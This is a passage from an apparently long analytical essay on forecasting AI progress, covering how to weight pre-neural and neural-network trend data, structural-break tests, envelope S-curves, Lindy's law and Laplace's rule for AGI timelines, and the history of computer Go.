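These figures assume that each year's noise affects only that year. Farmer and Lafond preferred a model in which shocks are permanent. Under this model, old data matter slightly less at first but stay useful for longer. The best slope estimate is the total change divided by the number of yearly steps, and its variance is *K*²/(*n* − 1), where *K* is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks. The slope variance from twenty old points is therefore about a fifth of that from five new ones, instead of about a sixty-sixth. If we choose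 *K* so that five new points are as uncertain as in the table, the old slope gets a weight of 0.62 for *d* = 0.1 and 0.09 for *d* = 0.5. With ten new points and *d* = 0.5, its weight is 0.04 instead of 0.01.

### Nobody knows the difference in slope

The data give only a rough estimate of *d*. The obvious estimate is the gap between the two fitted slopes, *B*₁ − *B*₂. Its variance is *v*₁ + *v*₂, nearly all of which comes from the five new points. In the example, its standard error is 0.16 a year, so if the true difference is 0.1, the estimate will fall between −0.21 and 0.41 in 95% of cases. A forecaster who puts it into the formula could give the old slope a weight as low as 0.13 or as high as 0.99, when the right weight is 0.71.

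Squaring the estimated gap also gives a biased estimate of *d*². The squared gap averages *d*² + *v*₁ + *v*₂, which is 0.035 here, more than three times the true *d*² of 0.01, so forecasters who use it will tend to give old data too little weight. Subtracting *v*₁ + *v*₂ removes the bias, but in this example the result would be negative more than half the time, and a squared difference can't be negative.

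Underestimating *d* increases the error more than overestimating it does. Suppose a forecaster assumes that *d* is 0.1 and gives the old slope a weight of 0.71, but the true difference is 0.5. The typical error is then 0.36 a year, more than double the 0.16 that comes from ignoring the old data. If the forecaster instead assumes 0.5 and the truth is 0.1, the typical error is 0.14, when 0.09 was possible. Ignoring the old data gives an error of 0.16 however large *d* is. For a forecaster with no idea about *d*, this protection against underestimating it is a much better reason to fit only neural network data than the claim that old data contain no information.

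A forecaster can use a rough idea of *d* without knowing its exact value. If *d* varies between tasks, the forecaster can replace *d*² in the formula with the average of *d*² across tasks. The forecaster could estimate that average from tasks with long records for both paradigms.

### Jumps that look like faster progress

The weighting formula uses two separate lines, one for each group. A single line through all the data behaves differently, and usually worse. Suppose that old and neural systems both improve at 0.1 a year, so the old slope is a perfect guide, but the switch to neural networks also brought a one-off tenfold gain, which is 1 on the log₁₀ scale. With twenty old points followed by five new ones, the single line has a slope of 0.138 even if there is no noise at all. A level shift of size *J* adds

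6*n*₁*n*₂*J* / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

to the slope, where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of old and new points and *n* is their sum.

The slope of the single line is a weighted average of three slopes. The slope within the older systems gets 51% of the weight, and the slope within the neural systems gets less than 1%. The other 48% goes to the slope of a line joining the average old point to the average new point, which includes the jump. A forecaster who fits one line to all the data therefore hardly uses the neural trend.

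The mistake can be hard to notice. At the end of the data, the single line is 0.34 below the true level, but it rises too fast, so it reaches the true path after about nine years and then overshoots. Someone who checked the forecast after five years would find it too low and might wrongly conclude that the slope was too shallow.

Speech recognition had a jump of this kind. According to *Performance Trends in AI*, error rates on conversational speech were levelling off well above 10% until 2011, when researchers combined deep networks with hidden Markov models, an older statistical method for sequences, and performance suddenly improved. It kept improving afterwards. A single trend line fitted to the whole period would spread part of the 2011 gain over the other years.

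AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures such jumps by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. In its chess data, a jump in 2007 equaled a bit over five years of progress, while the invented jump above equals ten. This unit is useful to forecasters because a jump can bring an arrival date forward by that many years without changing the slope.

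One way to avoid the false slope is to fit both groups with the same slope but separate levels. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (2018), a review of the statistical methods, calls this a partial structural change model, because only some coefficients change. It notes that such models can give more precise estimates. In the example, the model gives the correct shared slope, 0.1. But the estimate puts 98.5% of its weight on the older systems, which is close to optimal only if *d* is close to zero.

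### The Chow test

Econometricians have worked on a very similar problem for decades. Economic relationships change after wars, oil shocks and new tax laws, and forecasters have to decide whether to keep data from before the change. Chow (1960), in *Tests of Equality Between Sets of Coefficients in Two Linear Regressions*, asked whether additional observations belong to the same regression as an earlier set.

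The Chow test compares the same two models as the earlier AIC example, a single line and a separate line for each group. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the question is whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce. The test statistic is

*F* = [(*RSS*ₚ − *RSS*₁ − *RSS*₂) / *p*] / [(*RSS*₁ + *RSS*₂) / (*n* − 2*p*)]

where *RSS*ₚ belongs to the single line, *RSS*₁ and *RSS*₂ belong to the separate lines, and *p* is the number of coefficients in each line, which is two for a straight line.

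The thirty invented systems in that example had an *RSS* of 12 around one line and 10 around two. That gives *F* = (2/2) / (10/26) = 2.6. At the usual 5% level *F* has to exceed 3.37, so the Chow test doesn't reject a single line. Chance alone would produce an *F* this large about 9% of the time. Two lines had a slightly lower AIC on the same numbers because AIC is less strict. In large samples, choosing the model with the lower AIC would add two unneeded parameters about 14% of the time.

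Chow also covered the case in which the new group has too few observations to fit its own line. With a single new observation, the test is whether it falls inside the old line's prediction interval. A forecaster in early 2015 could have used this test to see whether one of the new Go networks was unusually strong or weak for its date, but could not have told a level shift from a change in slope with only one point.

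With more points, forecasters can test the two separately. The manual for Stata, a statistics package, writes the test as one regression with extra terms that apply only after the break:

*y* = *a* + *bt* + *D*(*α* + *δt*) + noise

Here *D* is 1 for the new group and 0 for the old. If *t* counts years from the break, *α* is the level shift and *δ* is the change in slope. The Chow test checks whether both are zero, and a forecaster who cares only about the rate can test *δ* alone. The groups don't have to be separate periods, so *D* can mark neural systems, including those that existed alongside the older methods.

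The test is weak when the new group is small. With twenty old points, five new ones and noise of a known size, a 5% test of *δ* would detect a true difference of 0.5 a year about 88% of the time, but a difference of 0.1 only about 10% of the time. A forecaster who finds no significant break after five years can conclude only that the difference probably isn't very large.

A statistically significant break can also be too small to be worth modelling. Boot and Pick (2020), in *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?*, argue that forecasters should ignore small breaks, because the uncertainty this modelling adds outweighs the bias it removes. Weighting the two slopes by their precision alone, ignoring the true difference *d* between them, is as accurate as using the new slope by itself when *d*² = *v*₁ + *v*₂, and more accurate when *d* is smaller. That threshold is a difference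 of 0.16 a year with five new points and 0.06 with ten. If the true difference is 0.1, pooling the slopes is therefore more accurate after five years, but using neural data alone is more accurate after ten.

Boot and Pick therefore test whether the difference exceeds the break-even point, while the standard test checks whether it is zero. For a known date and a 5% level, the squared difference divided by its variance has to exceed 7.00 instead of 3.84. In the example with five new points, the fitted slopes would have to differ by 0.42 a year instead of 0.31.

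The Chow test also assumes that the forecaster knew the break date beforehand. The econometrician Donald Andrews derived stricter thresholds for dates found by scanning the series, and Boot and Pick give his 5% threshold for one coefficient as 8.85, again instead of 3.84. The year 2012 is an awkward choice of break date for AI because AlexNet became famous for its results. The choice is easier to defend for a task whose results didn't help make AlexNet famous.

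### When data from before a break improve forecasts

Pesaran and Timmermann (2007), in *Selection of estimation window in the presence of breaks*, studied how much data from before a break forecasters should use. The standard advice was to use only the data since the break. They proved that this doesn't always minimize the squared forecast error. Including older data always increases the bias, but it also reduces the variance if the older data are no noisier than the new, and the lower variance can outweigh the added bias.

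In Pesaran and Timmermann's model, old data are more useful when the break is small, when few observations follow it, and when noise increased at the break. The weighting formula leads to the same conclusions. They also assume that the explanatory variables are independent of the noise, which is reasonable for a calendar date, and that no further break occurs before the date of the forecast. The second assumption is much harder to defend for AI.

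Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich (2013), in *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks*, derived the best weight for each observation when the average level of a series breaks once. The weights on the old observations add up to *v*₂/(*v*₁ + *v*₂ + *d*²), where *d* is now the difference in level. In their example, a series has 100 observations, with only five after the break. If the break is half the size of the noise, the best weights reduce the mean squared error to 90% of what equal weights give, compared with 97% for new data alone. If the break is twice the size of the noise, both methods reduce it to 26%. So the old data help noticeably only when the break is small.

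All these results are for forecasters who know the size of the break. Pesaran and Timmermann ran 5,000 simulations of each case to see what happens when forecasters have to estimate it. In one set, each simulation had 100 observations, with a break after the 75th. For a fairly small break, using only the data after the estimated break date reduced the mean squared error to 86% of what the full sample gave. Using the estimates to calculate the best mix of old and new data did slightly worse, at 88%. For a break twice as large, the figures were 40% and 43%.

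A large part of the problem was estimating when the break happened. When a small break came after the 25th observation, the average estimate put it at the 16th. AI forecasters have an advantage here, because they usually know which systems are neural. But knowing the date wasn't enough in the simulations. Given the true date of a small break after the 75th observation, the calculated mix reduced the error to 77%, while new data alone reduced it to 75%. Errors in estimating the size of the break were enough to cancel the mix's theoretical advantage.

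Averaging did better in some cases. For the small break, Pesaran and Timmermann reduced the error to 79% by averaging forecasts from every possible starting date, without estimating the break. For the large break, the same method reduced it only to 56%, much worse than the 40% from using new data alone. When there was no break, averaging raised the error by about 3%, and trying to estimate a break raised it by about 2%. Pesaran and colleagues found similar results with real data when they forecast the GDP of nine industrial economies from 1994 to 2009. Methods that relied on estimated break dates did poorly, and the largest improvement over equal weights came from weights that allowed for every possible break date.

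Other researchers have proposed different compromises. The University of Kansas' *New estimation method achieves optimal forecasts when market experiences structural breaks* (2022) describes a method that combines an estimate from the full sample with one from the new data, according to how severe the break is. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) describes one that drops the old data once the estimates from a longer and a shorter window differ by more than a threshold. In its example, 250 observations come before the break and 250 after. Using all 500 puts the estimated average halfway between the old and new levels, which adds a squared error of about a quarter of the squared difference between them. AI forecasters could use either method, but they would still have to estimate the size of the break from the data.

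Economists also disagree about how often breaks matter. In a large collection of macroeconomic series, Boot and Pick found that breaks large enough to affect forecasts were two to three times rarer than a standard test suggested. Bauwens, Koop and colleagues (2011) compared forecasting models on 60 macroeconomic series and found that breaks mattered for forecasting in the vast majority of them, though no single model consistently did best. Neither study measured how often AI trends break, and a change from search programs to neural networks may well be larger than most changes in an economy.

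AI records are also far shorter than those in these studies. Pesaran and Timmermann recommend at least two or three observations for each unknown parameter, which means four to six for a straight line, and their simulations with a single break always had at least 25 observations after it. The good results for new data alone therefore don't apply to a forecaster with five neural results. With so few points, old data could in theory help the most, but estimates of *d* are also the least reliable.

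## The argument for using the longer history of AI

Boot and Pick's thresholds and Pesaran and Timmermann's simulations are about estimating the current rate of a trend. Older data are more useful to a forecaster who wants to predict how well the best AI system will perform, whatever its method. AI's longer history includes changes of method. A forecaster who used only data from neural networks would have no example of another method replacing them, and so would have no basis for predicting what will happen if they stop improving.

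### Envelope trends

The performance of a single technology often follows an S-curve, improving slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears a limit. If a better technology takes over in time, the best available performance keeps rising. This longer trend is called an envelope. Robert Ayres, an American physicist and economist, was an early advocate of extending it to make forecasts, including in his 1969 book *Technological Forecasting and Long-Range Planning*. MarketingProfs' *Envelope S-Curves*, a guide for business forecasters, describes the envelope as a line that touches the S-curve of each successive technology, provided the technologies offer the same benefits.

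Suppose that each technology has a ceiling *r* times as high as the one before, and replaces it after *D* years. The envelope grows by a factor of *r* every *D* years, so its average slope on a logarithmic scale is

*b* = ln *r* / *D*

If the ceiling rises tenfold each time and replacements come every 15 years, the slope is 0.154 a year. The best performance then doubles every 4.5 years, even though each technology levels off. A forecaster can't estimate *r* or *D* from a single technology's curve, however much data there is on it, which is probably the best reason to look at a longer record.

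The inventor Ray Kurzweil plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy over the twentieth century and found exponential growth through five technologies: electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. A forecaster in the 1950s who had studied only vacuum tubes could have seen that they were hard to shrink further, but would have missed the growth that transistors made possible.

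The airspeed record partly supports the envelope argument. In 1939 a German propeller plane flew at 755 km/h. Jets broke that record within a few years, but a forecaster looking only at propeller planes might have expected little further progress, because propellers lose efficiency when their blade tips approach the speed of sound. In 1976 the SR-71, an American spy plane whose engines worked partly as ramjets at top speed, reached 3,530 km/h. The record had doubled about every 17 years since 1939. Extending that trend to 2026 gives about 28,000 km/h, but the 1976 record still stands.

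The blogger Scott Alexander discusses this example in his 2026 essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* ("sigmoid" is another word for S-curve). He counts three or four generations of engines and says the last one reached its limit at about 3,500 km/h. No country had enough reason to pay for the next one. An envelope can therefore stop rising for lack of money even when engineers still have ideas.

Alexander uses the example to concede that every trend ends, but he mainly argues that forecasters tend to expect the end too soon. The United Nations repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates were about to level off, and the International Energy Agency did the same for rising solar installations. One group made a similar mistake with AI time horizons in early 2026. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) likewise finds that energy forecasts have systematically underestimated the technologies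 that matter most for replacing fossil fuels, and identifies biases in the usual ways of fitting S-curves.

One difficulty is that early data contain very little information about the ceiling. The most common S-curve is the logistic curve

*y* = *a* / (1 + e^(−(*t* − *m*)/*w*))

where *a* is the ceiling, *m* the date of fastest growth and *w* a measure of how long the rise takes. Well before *m*, the curve is close to the exponential *a*e^((*t* − *m*)/*w*). Doubling *a* and moving *m* later by *w* ln 2 years leaves that exponential exactly as it was, so the data can't tell the two ceilings apart. A good theory of the technology could supply the ceiling instead. But Andersen, who tested for S-shaped growth in patents from 1890 to 1990, noted that no theory of S-curves had become dominant.

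### Computing power as a shared driver

The envelope argument would be stronger if one cause explained progress across all the methods, because that cause could continue when the method changed. Computing power is the obvious candidate. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) collected records of performance and computing power in five fields and fitted a line for each field to performance against the logarithm of computing power.

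| Field | Data points | Gain from ten times the computing power | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Temperature forecasts three days ahead | 22 | Error smaller by 0.33 °F | 94% |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 points on a 100-point scale | 87% |
| Oil exploration by BP | 33 | Success rate higher by 43 percentage points | 85% |

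Each doubling of computing power is associated with a gain of about 73 Elo points in chess and 74 in Go, although the chess data start with a 1957 program and the Go data include AlphaGo Zero, a neural program. The two games therefore seem to have about the same *k* in the earlier formula *b* = *kg* + *r*, where *k* is the gain per doubling and *g* is the number of doublings a year.

Computing power grew by 38% a year in chess and 95% a year in Go, which works out to about 34 Elo points a year in chess and 71 in Go. Thompson and colleagues therefore provide some support for pooling different methods on a chart of performance against computing power, but not on a chart of performance against date.

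Even the match in *k* could be partly a coincidence. The chess data measure computing power in positions examined per second and the Go data in arithmetic operations per second, so a tenfold increase in one isn't quite equivalent to a tenfold increase in the other. A typical Go program is also nearly 400 Elo points above or below the line. The Monte Carlo programs and their predecessors responded differently to faster processors, which the average of 74 points per doubling doesn't show.

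The percentages in the last column of the table are also easy to misread. Software improved over the same decades as hardware, so a regression on computing power alone counts any gains from software as gains from computing power. Thompson and colleagues cite a study which found that modern chess software could have matched Kasparov on an ordinary 1994 personal computer, with far less computing power than Deep Blue used. If better software can do that, the 88% figure for chess can't simply be read as hardware's share of the progress. Thompson and colleagues are more careful in their conclusion, where they credit computing power together with "the algorithm changes needed to harness it".

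Thompson and colleagues have better evidence that computing power causes some of the progress. The US weather service, for example, tests whether a forecast improves if the same computer runs for two hours instead of one. Organisations have also spent hundreds of millions of dollars on bigger machines, which they would be unlikely to do if the machines made no difference. Some fields have less data than others. About 200 papers described protein-folding systems, but only five of those systems had usable figures on computing power. The researchers had hoped to study four oil companies but kept only BP, because two had too few data points and Chevron's records looked unreliable.

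Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, add a second shared driver, the number of researchers. Their model is

*Y* = *A K*^0.2 *L*^0.8

where *Y* is the output of AI research, *K* the stock of computing power, *L* the number of people in relevant jobs and *A* a constant that they fit to the data. They took the exponent 0.2 from the share of research organisations' income that doesn't go to wages, so they didn't choose it to match AI's history. Computing power has doubled about every two years, and a quantity raised to the power 0.2 takes five times as long to double. That gives ten years, which is how long it took AI papers and patents to double.

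The model follows papers and patents reasonably well over the whole record. The AI winters, periods of disappointment and reduced funding between the 1970s and the 1990s, don't stand out. That is good evidence for continuity across methods, but papers and patents measure how much research people do. Performance on machine learning benchmarks doubled every 2.5 to 3 years, much faster than the model implies. Douglas and Verstyuk suspect that AI's share of all computing has risen, whereas their model holds it constant. Nvidia makes the chips that neural networks typically run on, and its revenue rose from 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. If Douglas and Verstyuk are right, the relationship between inputs and results may have stayed the same after the switch to neural networks while the inputs grew faster.

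### Hanson's view and the waves of AI history

Robin Hanson argues for the long record more directly in *AI Architecture*. He regards past track records as the best basis for estimating future progress, and finds large language models about as impressive as the best new systems of each earlier decade. He thinks more hardware and data alone won't turn language models into artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with a wide range of abilities at human level or better. That would take new architectures, or overall designs, and he sees recent advances as within the usual range of frequency and size for such innovations.

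Hanson gives no figures for that range. He proposes that somebody build a dataset of AI architectures to forecast the rate and size of innovations, so his claim about the usual range is a judgement made without one. He relies on the share of world income that pays for AI systems, which he says is still far below what it would be in an economy dominated by AI. A reader of the post objected that spending on a technology can fall while its use grows. If AI did a hundred times as much work at a thousandth of the price, spending on it would fall by 90%.

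In *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) fit a curve to the whole history of AI. They model the cumulative number of famous AI systems since 1950 as the sum of three logistic curves, with midpoints in 1957, 1993 and 2024. They conclude that the current wave was growing fastest around 2024 and will level off between 2035 and 2040 unless someone makes a fundamental breakthrough. They also expect such a breakthrough before the wave ends, as happened in the previous two waves, so their model is compatible with continued growth across successive waves.

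The steps in this envelope are very uneven. The fitted ceilings of the three waves are about 15, 63 and 1,665 systems, so the second wave is about four times as large as the first, and the third is 26 times as large as the second. The midpoints of the first two waves are 36 years apart, and those of the last two are 31 years apart. The growth rate, ln *r*/*D*, therefore implies a doubling time of 17 or 18 years for the first step and less than seven for the second. Two such different steps give a forecaster very little basis for predicting a fourth wave.

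The ceiling of the third wave is also uncertain, because the data end in 2023, just before the estimated midpoint. With the fitted *w* of 4.33 years, a ceiling twice as high and a midpoint three years later would produce nearly the same curve over the early years of the wave. Jin and colleagues also compared their three-wave model with a formula from research on financial bubbles, in which growth speeds up towards a critical date. The two models had nearly the same AIC (168.55 for the three waves and 168.88 for the bubble formula), but they imply very different futures. Both did much better than a plain exponential, which had an AIC of 443.68.

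Another drawback of counting famous systems is that it measures activity, which doesn't necessarily lead to improvement. Rezazadegan, Sharifzadeh and Magee (2024) make this point about counts of patents and papers in *Quantifying the progress of artificial intelligence subdomains using the patent citation network*. They give the example of wind power, which has more patents than MRI scanning but has improved much more slowly. They instead estimate a separate rate of improvement for each family of AI methods from how central its patents are in the citation network, using a formula fitted to 30 other technologies. However, this method infers the rates for AI methods instead of measuring them.

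### Selection after the fact

People usually choose examples of envelope trends after learning how they turned out. Suppose that when a technology reaches its limit, a successor arrives half of the time. Kurzweil's five computing technologies involved four successful replacements in a row, which would happen by chance in one case out of 16. Among 100 fields, about six would have such a history, and people would write about those. In each of them, the next successor would still have only a 50% chance of arriving.

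Thompson and colleagues' five fields raise a similar concern, because people in all of them were willing to pay for ever larger computers. The list doesn't include expert systems, which gained little from faster machines. A fairer test would start with a list of technologies drawn up before anyone knew which would have successors, and count how many of their envelopes continued.

An envelope also rises partly because of how people construct it. A record can't fall, so even a field with no progress will set new records for a while. If 100 equally skilled teams try one after another, the *n*th team has a 1/*n* chance of beating all the previous ones. The expected number of records, counting the first attempt, is

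1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 5.2

Most of those records come early, so this doesn't explain decades of steady exponential growth. But it means that a few record-setting systems from a field's early years are weak evidence of a trend.

### Which measure does the envelope track?

Whether an envelope continues can depend on what is measured. The airspeed record excludes the X-15, a rocket plane released from a bomber in flight, which reached nearly 7,300 km/h in 1967. A chart of the fastest crewed vehicles of any kind, including spacecraft, would have kept rising well past the SR-71. Progress in passenger travel would have stopped earlier and at a much lower speed, since most airliners still fly at around 900 km/h. All of these charts are valid, so the forecaster has to know which kind of speed the forecast is about.

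Kurzweil's chart tracks the price of computation, which is an input to AI. The trend has continued through many changes of AI method because most of those methods ran on the same chips. Forecasting performance from this trend requires *k*, which the chart does not help to estimate.

A performance envelope requires a task that every method can attempt, such as chess, Go, speech recognition or translation. The software tasks used to measure time horizons don't meet this requirement, so forecasters who most want to know what happens after language models have no performance envelope to extrapolate. They can still use the older history to estimate how often AI research has produced a major new method.

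### Waiting for the next new method

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), Scott Alexander used the longer history of AI to argue that AGI could come soon even if it needs a new paradigm. He was replying to people who think language models can never become AGI and conclude that AGI must be far away.

His estimate uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb according to which something that has lasted for *t* years will probably last about *t* more. Suppose that we arrive at a random moment in the gap between two advances. The fraction of the gap that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If *t* years have passed, the gap will last at least *s* more only if its total length is at least *t* + *s*, which means that the fraction already over is at most *t*/(*t* + *s*). The chance of that is

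*P*(at least *s* more years) = *t* / (*t* + *s*)

Setting this to one half gives *s* = *t*, and setting it to three quarters gives *s* = *t*/3. The transformer appeared nine years before Alexander's essay, so the median wait for an equally large advance is nine years, with a 25% chance that it comes within three. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, so the median wait for an advance as large as deep learning is 16 years, with a 25% chance that it comes within a little over five.

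The result depends on which advances count. Alexander's list of landmarks also includes the training methods behind chatbots, from 2022, and the reasoning models of 2024. If AGI needs only one more advance as large as reasoning models, *t* is two years and there is a 25% chance of AGI within eight months. These advances are changes within neural networks, so their dates come from the recent record. Only two gaps on his list come from the older history. One is between the first neural networks of the 1950s and the multilayer perceptron, which he dates to 1967, and the other is the 43 years between the multilayer perceptron and deep learning.

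Past data can't test Lindy's law very well either. Suppose someone repeats the forecast every month during that 43-year gap. Each time, the law gives a 25% chance that the next advance will arrive within a third of the time already elapsed. This happens only for forecasts made in the last quarter of the gap, which are 25% of the total. The same is true of a gap of any length, so Lindy's law would pass this test even if new paradigms arrived exactly every 43 years and anyone who noticed the pattern could have predicted the dates.

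The assumption that people ask at a random moment could be wrong. A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* pointed out that more people ask when AGI will arrive as time goes on. If their number doubles every five years, about half of all the people who ever ask will do so in the last five years before AGI arrives. A randomly chosen asker should then expect a wait of about five years, even if the field is much older. The same reasoning would shorten the expected wait for a new paradigm if more people ask about it as it gets closer. But people may also ask because of the last advance, as many did after ChatGPT. They then tend to ask near the start of the gap between advances, and the law makes the wait look too short.

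Alexander thinks Lindy's law overestimates the wait. New ideas may get harder to find as a field matures, but he argues that growth in the number of researchers usually makes up for this, and the number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast. He also expects AI systems to speed up the research. These reasons are plausible, but they rely on evidence about the current state of AI, and the law was meant as a default for people who don't trust such evidence.

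A larger gap in the argument is that the next advance as big as the transformer may not be the one AGI needs. If only half of such advances would be, the chance that the next one arrives within three years and is the right one is about 12%, down from 25%. If AGI needs two such advances and they arrive at a constant but unknown rate, the chance of getting both in that time is (*s*/(*t* + *s*))², or about 6%. Alexander does show that AGI could arrive in the early 2030s even if it needs one new paradigm, but the estimate is much less striking for people who think several pieces are missing.

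Alexander's other essay applies Lindy's law to the current trend in AI capabilities. He dates the trend from 2019, seven years before the essay, and gets a 22% chance that it ends within two years. Someone who treated AI as one continuous trend since 1956 would get 3%. The choice between a restricted and a pooled record therefore matters even when the forecaster doesn't fit a trend line.

### Would a new method continue the old trend?

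Alexander also claims that a new paradigm would most likely start at the level where language models stop improving, and then progress at the same rate. He argues that companies have little reason to bet on new methods while more computing power still improves the results of the current one. If that stops, he expects a few months of confusion while they try out proposals they already have, and then a return to the old trend. In terms of the Chow test, he expects no level shift and no change in slope.

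The first half of the claim is partly true by definition. A new method joins the envelope only when it performs at least as well as the best existing one, so the envelope can't drop when methods change. It can jump, as it did in speech recognition in 2011, or stay flat while the new method catches up. The transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT. Alexander attributes most of that delay to scaling up, and says a new method could use the large computers that companies have already built. That seems right for a method that runs well on the same chips and learns from similar data. A method that needs different hardware, or experience with the physical world, could take much longer.

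A new method need not improve at the same rate as the one it replaces. If the old method is still improving when the new one overtakes it, the new one must be improving faster, at least at that moment. If the old method has stopped improving, any new method that keeps improving at a steady rate will eventually overtake it, even if that rate is much slower than the old method's in its best years. In Go, the switch to Monte Carlo programs sharply increased the yearly gain from better hardware.

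Computing power could keep the rate of progress similar if both methods gained about as much from each doubling of it, as chess and Go programs seem to have done in Thompson and colleagues' data. Companies would also have to keep buying more computing power, and they might not if a stall in language models reduced their revenue. The airspeed record stopped rising in a similar way, when nobody would pay for the next technology.

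### Counting from 1956 or from 2012

The oldest formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened comes from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who used the sunrise as his example. According to *A Natural Law of Succession*, he took the sun to have risen on all 1,826,213 days of recorded history, and put the chance that it would not rise the next day at 1 in 1,826,215.

To apply the rule to AGI, treat each year as a trial with the same unknown chance *p* of success, and start by considering every value of *p* from 0 to 1 equally likely. A given *p* has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of producing *n* failures in a row. After *n* years without AGI, the average value of *p* is

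∫*p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* / ∫(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1 / (*n* + 2)

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. AI research began as a field in 1956, at a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. Counting 70 years without AGI since then gives a chance of 1/72, or 1.4%, for the next year. Someone who thinks that only the deep learning era is relevant would count 14 years from 2012 and get 1/16, or 6.3%. Leaving out the older history makes the estimate more than four times as high.

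Laplace's rule is almost the same as Lindy's law. If we count nine yearly failures since the transformer, Laplace's rule gives a 23% chance of success within three years, and Lindy's law gives 25%. With monthly trials, Laplace's rule gives 24.8%. Doubts about one formula therefore usually apply to the other.

The main objection to Laplace's rule in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) is that it starts from a 50% chance of success in the first year. Someone using it in 1956 would have given AGI a 91% chance of arriving within ten years. The answer also depends on the length of a trial, which should make no difference. Two-year trials give 83%, and monthly trials give 99%. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026) raises the further problem that different starting assumptions meant to express ignorance give different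 answers from the same data. A common alternative, the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight on values of *p* near 0 and 1, and gives 0.7% counting from 1956 and 3.3% counting from 2012.

Davidson keeps the yearly trials but starts from a more realistic chance of success in the first year. If that chance is *p*, his preferred version gives a chance in the next year, after *n* failures, of

1 / (1/*p* + *n*)

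Laplace's rule is the special case where *p* is one half. Davidson's central value for *p* is 1/300. The table shows the chance of AGI in the next year after counting failures up to 2026.

| Count from | Failed years | Laplace's rule | *p* = 1/50 | *p* = 1/100 | *p* = 1/300 | *p* = 1/1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 70 | 1.4% | 0.83% | 0.59% | 0.27% | 0.09% |
| 2000 | 26 | 3.6% | 1.3% | 0.79% | 0.31% | 0.10% |
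| 2012 | 14 | 6.3% | 1.6% | 0.88% | 0.32% | 0.10% |

When *p* is 1/300, the start date hardly matters. Someone who expected AGI to be that difficult learns little from 14 failures and not much more from 70, because both numbers are small compared with 300. The start date does matter when *p* is 1/50, because counting from 2012 then nearly doubles the estimate.

Davidson also tries starting in 5000 BC, on the theory that people have always wanted to automate their work. If every year since then counts equally, the chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036 falls from 4.2% to 0.22%. But technology advanced far less in a year in ancient Egypt than in a year in the 1990s. When he weights each year by an estimate of its technological progress, the 7,000 years before 1956 amount to 139 modern ones, and the chance is 3.1%. The same reasoning would give less weight to the early decades of AI, when far fewer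 people worked in the field.

The value of *p* matters much more than the start date, and Davidson bases it mostly on evidence from outside AI. He considers how often scientific fields achieve their ambitious goals, how rarely technologies transform society, and how long mathematicians take to resolve famous conjectures (about 1 in 170 are resolved each year). He finds the scientific fields most informative, and his 11 examples of success in them took a median of 75 years. After adjusting for having selected successes, he estimates a 25% chance of AGI within 100 years of effort, which corresponds to *p* = 1/300. He calls all these arguments fairly weak and considers anything from 1/1000 to 1/100 reasonable. A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* went further, arguing that a "first trial" is too unclear an event to have a sensible probability.

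The definition of a trial also makes a large difference. Davidson also tried defining a trial as a percentage increase in total research effort or in the computing power behind the largest AI systems. Because he expected both to grow quickly, these definitions gave many more trials before 2036. The central estimate for AGI by then rose from 4% with calendar years to 8% with research effort and 15% with computing power. Combining several versions, he settled on about 8%.

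Davidson's framework deliberately leaves out evidence of how close AI has come to AGI or how fast it is approaching. He says that for some people this is the most important evidence. He wrote in 2021, so anyone who used his formula unchanged in 2026 would ignore everything AI systems had learned to do since.

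## Tasks that moved from other methods to neural networks

Go, image classification, chess and machine translation all have records from before and after neural networks became the main method, so we can check how well the older trends predicted later progress. The older trend was accurate in chess and off by a couple of years in Go. It greatly underestimated progress in image classification, and probably in machine translation too.

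### Go

Before 2015, the best Go programs needed a handicap to beat top professionals, and the size of the handicap is a useful measure of their strength. The website computer-go.info puts programs and humans on one scale by treating a 9-dan professional, the highest rank, as 9 dan on the amateur scale and counting a handicap of *n* stones as *n* − ½ dan. A program that beats a 9-dan professional with four stones therefore plays at about 9 − 3.5 = 5.5 dan.

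Monte Carlo programs reached that level quickly and then stalled. *Computer Go* lists a 2010 win by MogoTW over a 5-dan professional with a seven-stone handicap, which implies a strength of about 1 dan. In 2012 Zen beat the 9-dan professional Takemiya Masaki with a four-stone handicap, and in 2013 Crazy Stone beat Yoshio Ishida with the same handicap. Crazy Stone beat another top professional, Norimoto Yoda, in 2014, but The Escapist reports that it still needed four stones. So the programs gained about four grades from 2010 to 2012 and none from 2012 to 2014, although single games are weak evidence of strength.

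That left a gap of 3.5 stones. At the long-run rate of one stone a year, programs would have closed it in late 2015 if we start from Zen's win in early 2012, or in late 2017 if we start from Crazy Stone's in early 2014.

Many people expected computers to take much longer to beat the best humans at Go. In 1997 the New York Times wrote that it might take "a hundred years", as quoted in *Notch one more for computers*. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, guessed in 2014 that it would take another ten. But Brundage points out that nobody had surveyed experts rigorously, and that some were more optimistic. In early 2015 he asked Michael Bowling, who had built a program that essentially solved one form of poker, and Bowling said five years at most. By then there was also new evidence from Clark and Storkey's network of December 2014, which beat GNU Go in 86% of games without any search, according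 to the Chessprogramming wiki. The wiki also lists a magazine article from the same month predicting that neural networks would soon beat the best humans.

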